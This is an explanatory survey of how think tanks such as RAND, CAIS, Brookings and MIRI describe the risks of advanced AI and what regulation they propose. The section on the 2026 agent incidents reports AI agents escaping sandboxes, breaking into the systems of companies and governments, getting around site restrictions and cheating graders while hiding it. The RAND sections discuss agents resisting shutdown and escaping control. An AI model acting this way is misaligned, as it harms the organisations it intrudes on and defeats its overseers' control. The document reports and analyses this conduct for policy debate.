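# How think tanks describe the risks of highly capable AI and what regulation they propose

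## What think tanks are and what they mean by highly capable AI

A think tank is a research body, usually non-profit, that publishes analysis and proposals to influence public policy. It cannot make or enforce rules, but it can give legislators and officials definitions, forecasts, draft clauses and a platform, and they now draw on all of these when they decide how to govern very capable AI. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, presented his plan for AI legislation in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Michael Frank, a senior fellow there, followed with his own advice in CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*. That September Representative Ted Lieu of California joined Brookings' webinar *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) to explain his bill for a national AI commission.

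Think-tank researchers also help write more official documents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey initiated by governments at a 2023 summit, lists writers from the Carnegie Endowment and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and names RAND among its reviewers. Unlike most think-tank papers, it recommends no policies.

A paper published by a think tank may not represent the institution's position. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) states that it takes no institutional positions on public policy and that the views expressed are the authors' own. "Carnegie proposes" is therefore shorthand for what some named people at Carnegie propose, and their colleagues may disagree.

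RAND, the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace are general institutes that study dozens of subjects, including AI. The Cato Institute (libertarian) and the R Street Institute (free markets, limited government) have a declared political outlook, so readers can often guess their view of a new agency, though not necessarily their reasons. Other bodies are more specialised. The AI Futures Project works almost entirely on forecasting the development of AI, while the Institute for Progress works on science and innovation policy and has made AI one of its main concerns.

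Think tanks are harder to distinguish from campaign groups. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) publishes research on AI risk, but it also led a public statement against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The statement appeared the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale in November 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) count more than 1,000 signatories in *AISN #86*, the centre's own newsletter. Collecting signatures against a company is campaigning, though it does not make the centre's research wrong.

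### Levels of capability

"Highly capable AI" is a loose phrase, and institutes that seem to disagree sometimes have different levels of capability in mind. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the term refers to different models each year. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of task, such as summarising text and writing code. Anton Korinek, the economist who moderated the Brookings webinar, extended the term "frontier model" to systems that nobody had yet built but that he could foresee.

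A statute needs a more precise definition, so drafters often set a threshold for compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI. They can measure compute by the number of calculations performed. Adam Thierer of R Street objected at the webinar that he had yet to see a metric that made sense.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Some institutes define it by performance on tests and others by the ability to replace workers, so two forecasts of "AGI" may be about different events. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

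AGI might lead to superintelligence through automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. If each generation of models does much of the work on the next, the interval between generations may shrink, and the step from AGI to superintelligence could take far less time than reaching AGI did. That depends on what else limits research, such as the supply of chips or the time that experiments take. Bengio and colleagues consider such an acceleration plausible up to 2030, along with a slowdown or a continuation of current trends. They also stress that capabilities are "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at hard problems and fail at easy ones. AI could therefore take over a large part of AI research before it matches people at everything else, and a law that applies only once AGI exists might come into force too late to affect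 the process its drafters worry about.

### Kinds of risk

Korinek divided the dangers into misuse and accident, while Bengio and colleagues divided them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A slightly different division works better for comparing what think tanks recommend.

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in hacking. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

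Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. Some definitions are stricter than others. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and in February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines it only by whether humans can reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel's definition arguably covers an agent that goes unnoticed for three months and then stops when someone shuts it down, but Bengio and colleagues' does not.

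At the Brookings webinar, CAIS director Dan Hendrycks described two ways humans could lose control of AI. In one, a system acquires a wrong goal and pursues it against human opposition. In the other, firms hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, events move faster than people can follow, and human oversight becomes nominal, even though no system rebels.

Power concentration means that a small group gains outsized economic, political or military power by controlling advanced AI. It gets less attention than the risks above. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international survey, complained about this in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, where he mentioned monopolies and politicians who might use AI against their opponents.

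The last category, social and economic harm, includes job losses, discrimination, scams and people's growing reliance on AI for thinking and companionship. Much of this is already observable, which is why some institutes put it first. Some of it is still uncertain. For example, Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, found no effect on total employment but some decline in demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

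### Regulatory tools

The proposals draw on a fairly short list of instruments.

- Disclosure rules make a developer publish, or file with a regulator, what it knows about a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, as California's SB 53 does in part.
- Incident reporting obliges a developer to tell a public authority when a system has caused harm or come close to it.
- Outside testing lets people who do not work for the developer examine a model, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does at the US Commerce Department.
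- Licensing forbids a company to build or sell certain models until a regulator has given permission.
- Liability makes a developer or user pay for the harm that an AI system causes.
- Compute limits cap the computation that a developer may use, or restrict who may have the chips.
- Treaties commit states to common limits, which they then need some means of verification to check.

Liability applies mainly after harm occurs, and it deters through the fear of having to pay damages. Licensing and compute limits apply beforehand, so they require a regulator to judge a danger that may not yet have appeared. Regulation in the United States also raises the issue of preemption, in which a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject.

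### The licensing debate of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. US policymakers then had to decide how to respond, if at all, and some people proposed requiring developers of the largest models to have a licence.

Frank, writing for CSIS that summer, accepted the premise of the statement but resisted heavy regulation. He wanted Congress to begin with extinction risk, partly because it drew support from both parties and partly because even a small chance of extinction deserves attention. NASA, he noted, spends about $150 million a year looking for dangerous asteroids. But he warned against "regulatory moats", rules so costly to meet that they protect established companies from new ones. He proposed modest remedies.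 Large developers might have to appoint a chief AI safety officer, and staff on the most advanced projects could earn safety certificates like those in aerospace. Existing agencies would apply existing law, and the courts would decide who was liable. Frank admitted that there were few mature ideas for limiting extinction risk, and a safety officer seems unlikely to stop a company whose leaders are determined to go ahead.

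At a Brookings panel on 14 September 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, said she thought licensing would come but that nobody yet knew what a licence should require. She proposed that developers first register their largest models with a national agency and disclose each model's size, training data, known capabilities and test results. No one could sell, buy or use the services of one that was unregistered. The agency could withdraw a registration from the first day, and it would gain the expertise to write standards later. Hendrycks argued that every company would like to be more careful, but any that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, so companies need common standards and a referee. He favoured controlling AI through compute because the United States has substantial influence over the supply of the relevant chips.

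Thierer rejected most of this. He saw a "war on computation" in the making, and said that giving governments sweeping powers over information technology would create a very real danger in order to avert a hypothetical one. He counted 434 federal agencies with 2.2 million employees and asked why Congress should add another before it had used those. He said regulators should judge what AI does in medicine or transport and leave the design of systems alone. He also doubted that foreign rivals would comply, noting that China had 227 of the world's 500 top supercomputers against 118 in the United States, and that the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention on biological weapons and cheated. Hendrycks replied that the supercomputer ranking presumably counted machines built on general-purpose processors, which matter little for AI, and that American companies were far ahead in specialised chips.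 On cheating, he said only that shared dangers such as engineered pandemics made bargaining worth a try.

The panelists argued heatedly but agreed on some points. Thierer did not object to "certain types of registration" and thought some transparency was practical. Hadfield agreed with him that it was too early to move to licences. Lieu saw the least value in registration, because so few companies could train such models that the government more or less knew who they were. Hadfield replied that the government could know who the companies were without knowing what they had built, and three years later hers looks like the stronger point.

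### The agent incidents of 2026

AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions, communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which draws on the two companies' disclosures and an investigation by the independent evaluator METR. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026) reports that agents at Anthropic had also reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Members of Congress demanded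 urgent action.

Governments were among those affected. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 July, while Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) puts it in June. The agent took no personal information, and the deputy prime minister called what it did reach "not particularly sensitive". Australian security agencies had not detected the intrusion, and OpenAI reported it on 10 September by emailing a department's generic address. The government closed the portal and opened an inquiry, which will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

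Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described further cases, some on the websites of American federal, state and local agencies. For instance, Claude had worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee and submitted a sensitive form on a real site. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the conduct much less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

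A week later, OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents, the earliest from January and most from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company learned of many of them only months after they happened. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused its request. Its written reasoning included the question of whether this was ethical, but it carried on. The AI grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. Bengio suggests that because training rewards high scores, cheating that the grader misses gets rewarded and becomes more likely. One case of lenient grading does not prove this explanation, but it is what one would expect if the explanation were right. OpenAI has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all of that activity.

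The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment came together in a real system. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, and it regards neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Bengio co-chairs the panel and leads the international survey, so the two sources are not fully independent. The companies did halt the activity, and the known damage was small. The incidents establish more firmly that developers could not always see what their own agents were doing. Verma's central worry in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, is that companies have tightened containment, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

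### Acting before the evidence is in

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, trace this difficulty to David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. A government can still change a technology's course early on, but it cannot yet foresee the effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. A related "pacing problem" is that legal institutions cannot keep up with technical change. ("Pacing" also has a newer sense, deliberately managing the speed of frontier AI development, which employees of AI companies asked for in an open letter of July 2026.) Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of Collingridge's problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early risks locking in useless or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive data risks leaving society exposed.

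Advocates of regulatory restraint credit the light rules of the 1990s with the growth of the internet, while advocates of precaution blame the same rules for the harm social media did later. Carvão and colleagues also cite George Stigler's 1971 argument that regulation tends to serve the industry it regulates, because a few large firms care far more about the rules than the public does. This is a reason to avoid careless early rules, but it gives little support to letting the firms supervise themselves.

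The incidents of 2026 complicate the dilemma, because much of the missing evidence was in the companies' own logs, unread or unpublished. A duty to monitor and report would have brought some of it out sooner, and seems worthwhile even if the feared risk never materialises. It would help less against a harm that is irreversible the first time it clearly occurs. Institutes that expect small, correctable failures can cite the summer as an example of coping with problems as they arise, but others expect more capable agents to hide better, and can point to the months when nobody noticed what was happening.

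Any proposal therefore has to specify which risk it is meant to reduce and how soon that risk is expected, since a regulator that takes three years to set up would come too late for a danger expected in two. It also has to specify the rule, who would enforce it, and, because almost no AI regulation passes quickly, what governments and companies should do in the meantime.

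## RAND and the Center for AI Safety: advanced AI as a national security problem

RAND advised the US government on nuclear weapons through much of the Cold War, and it treats very capable AI similarly, as something that might upset the balance of power between states and that officials need to plan for in advance. Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's division for global and emerging risks, and his colleague Joel Predd set out this approach in a February 2025 paper, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The next month, Mitre summarized it for a US Senate subcommittee in testimony of the same title (Mitre, 2025).

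Mitre defined AGI as AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. He gave no date for its arrival, saying only that it was plausible and that its consequences would be so profound that the government should plan for it. But he asked the senators what they would do if, within a few years, a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers.

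### Five problems

Mitre begins with "wonder weapons", capabilities that appear suddenly and decide a conflict. His example is a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences that the victim of a first cyberattack could not retaliate with one of its own. Whoever had such a weapon first would gain a large advantage, and the prospect of that advantage could speed up the race.

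A slower danger is a shift in national power. AGI could change whether it is easier for armies to hide or to find each other, whether a few precise weapons beat a mass of cheap ones, and whether centralised command works better than decentralised command. The history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology widely matters more than inventing it, so a country could reach AGI first and still lose ground to one that made better use of it.

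The problem of empowered non-experts is a form of misuse. Mitre imagines a "malicious mentor" that teaches an amateur the steps for making a dangerous weapon, such as virulent malware, and puts them in context. He concedes that building a weapon of mass destruction takes much more than knowing how, but he thinks progress in related fields, including AI agents that carry out some of the tasks, is also lowering the practical barriers.

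Mitre uses the term "artificial entities" for AI systems with enough autonomy to count as actors in their own right. One with advanced programming skills might break out of its confinement and operate across the internet in ways its makers never intended. In the extreme case, it would resist being switched off because that would prevent it from reaching its goal. Such a breakout was hypothetical in March 2025, but the agent incidents of 2026 include real examples.

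The remaining problem is instability, which the race to build AGI could cause even if nobody succeeded. Governments act on their beliefs about a rival's progress and intentions, so a mistaken belief that the rival is close to AGI could lead to an arms build-up or a preemptive attack.

RAND warns against a strategy built for any one of these problems because the remedies conflict. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises remarks in which Mitre said that progress against one problem can make another worse. A crash programme to get the wonder weapon first would alarm rivals and tempt developers to neglect keeping agents under control. Strict limits on who may use the best models would hinder amateurs with bad intentions, but would also slow the adoption on which national power depends.

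RAND's proposals for the government are therefore rather general. In the video of his testimony, Mitre asked that national security officials learn the true state of the technology, which is hard for them because private companies develop it. He wanted the armed forces to look for military uses, with enough computing power and suitable networks for operators to experiment. That search would include "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", which is the kind of activity that would worry Beijing. He also wanted agencies to write plans now for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. None of these proposals obliges an AI company to do anything, so there is hardly anything to enforce.

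### The "Day After AGI" exercises

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential* that AGI's effects are potentially so large, and so uncertain in form, that the United States is unlikely to deal with them mainly by legislating in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, which can be rehearsed, and this gives RAND's researchers a reason to ask for plans before rules. RAND's platform for rehearsing these crises is also called Infinite Potential, and several reports on its "Day After AGI" exercises use the name.

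Each exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. RAND selects ten to sixteen people for their careers and knowledge. They usually play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players read intelligence reports about a crisis, discuss options and recommend a course to the president. The story then moves forward, and they repeat the process. Introducing the first published report in the series, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations on its web page.

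*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. A leading American company then says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support. Players immediately had to decide whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and to have a settled framework for dealing with the companies. To speed up American development, they often proposed capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving the laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

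The players disagreed about China. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage were more willing to accept measures that helped American developers but made a crisis with China more dangerous. They also wanted to act so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Players' views on how much time was left depended on what they took "AGI" to mean, so better intelligence about China would not have resolved some of their disagreement over strategy.

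In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which Smith and colleagues ran four times, the United States suffers a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, investigators trace it to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motive. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they put great weight on finding out quickly who was responsible. They doubted that the government could do this alone, since private companies employ much of the talent and much of the evidence is on private networks. Many thought that by the second turn it might be too late for any effective response. They asked for rapid analysis of AI systems, backup communications and infrastructure, and a plan for identifying and shutting down compromised machines. The Medicare intrusion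 in Australia was a smaller case in which a government relied on a private company, since it depended on OpenAI to learn of the intrusion.

RAND's later paper *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic.

The exercises are limited as evidence, and Girven presents them as preparation, not prediction. RAND chose the players and wrote the crises, and people who face an emergency without a plan will naturally conclude that the country needs one. The split over China is more interesting because the players had the same facts. But nobody assigned their beliefs at random, so belief in a first-mover advantage may make people hawkish, or hawkish people may be quicker to believe in it.

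### Why the United States and China might race anyway

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the belief in a first-mover advantage mathematically. They define AGI as technology that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks, and assume it would be a sharp break from existing AI. Two identical countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which shifts resources away from reducing risk and makes the resulting AGI riskier. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff A. The other receives B and can still adopt the technology afterwards.

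A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the incentives. In it, A is 10 and B is 4. A country that accelerates alone is certain to come first, and otherwise the chances are even. A hurried AGI does expected harm of 2 to each country, whoever built it.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Own country keeps to baseline | 7 | 2 |
| Own country accelerates | 8 | 5 |

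Accelerating gives a country a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 5, although both would get 7 if they held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If the expected harm rises from 2 to 4, the bottom row becomes 6 and 3, and the top right-hand cell becomes 0. A country that expects its rival to hold back now does best by holding back too (7 against 6), but one that expects its rival to accelerate still does best by accelerating (3 against 0). Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. The game changes in this way when the expected harm exceeds half the difference between A and B.

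The RAND model gives similar results. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk, countries tend to accelerate. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour speed until countries build ways of coordinating on a shared understanding of the danger. On this view, convincing evidence of risk that both governments can see is itself a means of slowing the race. However, the model cannot measure the actual size of the risk or the prize, and it assumes a single winner. If both countries succeeded within months of each other and shared the benefits about equally, A and B would be close in value and the countries would have much less reason to hurry.

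Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about the two powers. Cooperation would give them the highest economic growth, but in a game played once the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Wonder weapons, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and repeated play all make matters worse. The effect of repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition can sustain cooperation in the textbook prisoner's dilemma, where each side fears losing the other's goodwill. Conditions for cooperation, particularly on nonproliferation, appear when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

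*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania, presents conflicting views on whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the long period before AGI, when governments are uncertain about each other, and suggests that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that racers cut corners. He forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work and will greatly lower the barriers to cyber warfare and biological weapons. Kreps's argument requires the race to be open as well as fast, but competitors for a decisive military advantage have little reason to be open.

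### The Superintelligence Strategy

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety proposed a different use for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he published in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the centre's political arm, treats the paper as the centre's own. Its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper* calls the paper the "most implementable approach yet" to national security in the age of AI, and divides it into deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

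Nonproliferation means keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors, by securing chips, information and the AI systems themselves. Competitiveness means making more AI chips in the United States and giving AI agents a legal framework. These are fairly conventional proposals, and most of the controversy has been about deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

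1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even escape the threat of nuclear retaliation.
2. Rivals could not trust it to refrain. Russia, for instance, would take no comfort from an American promise of peaceful use.
3. If the state lost control of its system, the rivals would be in danger as well, so they have reason to fear both the success and the failure of the project.
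4. The likeliest route to such dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research with full autonomy. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.
5. Frontier projects are exposed to disruption, because they depend on very large data centres and fragile supply chains and tend to have poor security.
6. Rivals thus have the motive and the means to interfere, by anything from covert disruption to physical damage. A government that expects interference has less to gain from a bid for dominance.

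The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. The resemblance is partly misleading, because MAD rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has finished its AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

They argue that states will threaten each other's AI projects whatever anyone recommends, and that the task is to make the threats orderly. They propose graduated steps of escalation, talks about red lines, and measures for transparency and verification. They also advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival would see the protection as a drastic escalation. The arrangement would only have to last some years, until states could move to one they can verify. Until then, rivals would enforce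 it through their ability to do damage. This is unusual for regulation, because the same state would detect a violation, judge it and punish it.

### Would the threats work?

James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, challenges the opening premise, arguing that AGI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. An attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, randomise its behaviour, disconnect systems from networks or deliver its weapons by other means. If Fearon is right, even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more about small groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. But Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same volume that leaders act on their beliefs. Fear of a disarming strike might provoke an attack even if such a strike was impossible.

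Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts that either country would gain a decisive lead. He and Oscar Delaney say that China and the United States are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could widen this gap very quickly, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that the companies planning for one are wrong.

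The most damaging objection seems to be that governments may not see a rival's AI progress clearly enough to act in time. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says the scheme depends on there being some level of progress that outsiders can monitor, and interrupt in time to forestall smarter-than-human AI. Jason Ross Arnold disputed this assumption in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits and his centre funds. Arnold argued that governments see rival AI development poorly and that a sudden jump could catch them unprepared. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, raises a similar doubt in its August 2026 analysis of competition with China, which allows that AGI may emerge in a way that is "neither discrete nor observable" (CNAS 2026).

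Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence does not require exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the power grid. This is a fair point about ambiguity, but it does not fully answer the objection. Minor attacks on the grid may be hard to classify, but a major one is unmistakable because the power goes out. Whether AI assists researchers or has replaced them depends on how a company organises its work, and the two may look the same from outside the data centre. Even OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing. A foreign intelligence service would presumably find it harder still to judge how autonomous a rival's research had become, unless the verification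 that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for was in place.

Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with David Abecassis, another critic, about how fast a recursion would be. Abecassis argued that it might take days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. MAIM requires a recursion slow enough for rivals to intervene, but not so slow and patchy that no state gets the commanding lead that would justify intervening. Nobody knows whether the transition will fall within that range.

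RAND's researchers focused on whether the threat is credible and safe. Iskander Rehman, Michael Mazarr and a third colleague replied to the paper in 2025, and Mazarr repeated the argument in early 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also says the threat might not deter, because a government loses much the same thing whether it gives up its programme or an enemy destroys it, so it might as well continue and risk an attack.

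To some extent the two sides have different attacks in mind. Disrupting one leading project takes much less than destroying a country's AI industry, though the project may recover. Hendrycks and Khoja make a partial concession on deterrence. They say MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to press on, because defending the project would use up money and talent, and ignoring repeated warnings would reveal the state's intentions. This is a reasonable case for delay, but it is weaker than the original claim that no power would dare attempt a monopoly, though they still believe that in practice no state would accept the losses.

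Mazarr's most serious objection is that the doctrine would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side scrutinising the other almost to the point of paranoia and ready to start a war on ambiguous signs. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the AI race instead, arguing that rivals would spy and prepare sabotage even without the doctrine. When Rehman and colleagues call the threats "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description fits the bid for total dominance instead. They are probably right that rivals are already tempted to sabotage each other, but it does not follow that governments should announce that they will. Nuclear deterrence was stable, as Mazarr observes, because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a willingness to do so.

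### RAND's alternative: resilience

Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. His plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, also includes better intelligence on AI progress everywhere, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience: stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, disaster recovery, and AI facilities that are dispersed, duplicated and defended. He admits that promises between two such distrustful governments would achieve little by themselves.

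His confidence rests on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, so that no single moment will give either country total superiority. He expects separate harms to accumulate, some from misuse and some from loss of control, and he thought the first might come within months. The agent incidents of the following summer fit that expectation reasonably well, but they are weaker evidence that progress will be gradual. If AI research is one of the fields in which AI improves fastest, uneven progress will not necessarily slow the whole process.

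Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, come to a similar position without betting on a particular speed. They argue that the United States should make its AI industry hard to knock out and develop ways of countering AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes. They aim neither to win the race nor to slow it. The strategy has the advantage of suiting several of Mitre's five problems at once. But it conflicts with MAIM, because a government cannot make the same data centre both resilient and vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller want resilient AI facilities because an enemy would gain less by attacking them, while Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay vulnerable because the vulnerability restrains their owners.

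Resilience leaves the incentive to race largely unchanged, so RAND's researchers look to diplomacy to reduce it. According to a RAND paper described in the newsletter *Reducing AI Risks* (RAND, 2025), cooperation with China will require deliberate diplomatic work, starting now. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) connect the two concerns in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their own affairs, and that people will have time to build the institutions this requires only if rival states are stable enough.

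*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), the newest of these papers, addresses people who regard caution as a handicap. It draws on sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", according to which complex and tightly connected systems will occasionally fail however careful their operators are. Jackson argues that if damaging AI incidents become a permanent feature of life, the benefit left after the damage is what matters, and a country that manages risk well may come out ahead of one that merely builds the best model. This makes resilience a low-regret measure, worthwhile even if superintelligence never comes, though it would help less against an accident from which recovery was impossible.

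Almost all of this is advice to governments about their own conduct. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues' volume, come closer to proposing a rule that would bind companies. They think ordinary arms control is hopeless for AI, because military and civilian systems are often functionally identical and inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They propose instead a cartel of leading states and firms that would make military AI recognisable, for example by verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware. Members would enforce the standards by controlling access to markets and state resources. A company that depends on government contracts would have good reason to join, but one with plenty of private customers might decide it didn't need to.

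## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: a treaty to prohibit superintelligence

Unlike Vaynman and Volpe, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, thinks ordinary arms control could work for AI. It also thinks nothing milder would be enough. MIRI spent years on the technical problem of alignment, making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, and now puts much of its effort into persuading governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In September 2025 its best-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its thesis.

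A month later the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a short statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including researchers and public figures, but the statement did not explain how a prohibition would work. In November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presented a draft treaty to implement such a prohibition. All four authors work on MIRI's technical governance team. Scher and colleagues (2026) later published a shorter version under the same title in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It has the same design and limits but omits the treaty text and appendices.

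### The extinction argument

MIRI's argument starts from the stated aim of many AI companies to surpass people at all cognitive tasks. Within five years, these companies went from systems that could not hold a conversation to ones that solve hard exam questions. If AI takes over AI research, the remaining progress might take months or a few years. The forecasters whom Scher and colleagues cite gave median dates for that threshold between 2028 and 2033. Mazarr's "thousand incremental steps" are the obvious rival picture, since gradual progress would leave time to notice and correct problems. MIRI replies that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so a government that waits for the right moment may miss it. This is a reason to stop early, but it is hardly evidence that the transition will be fast.

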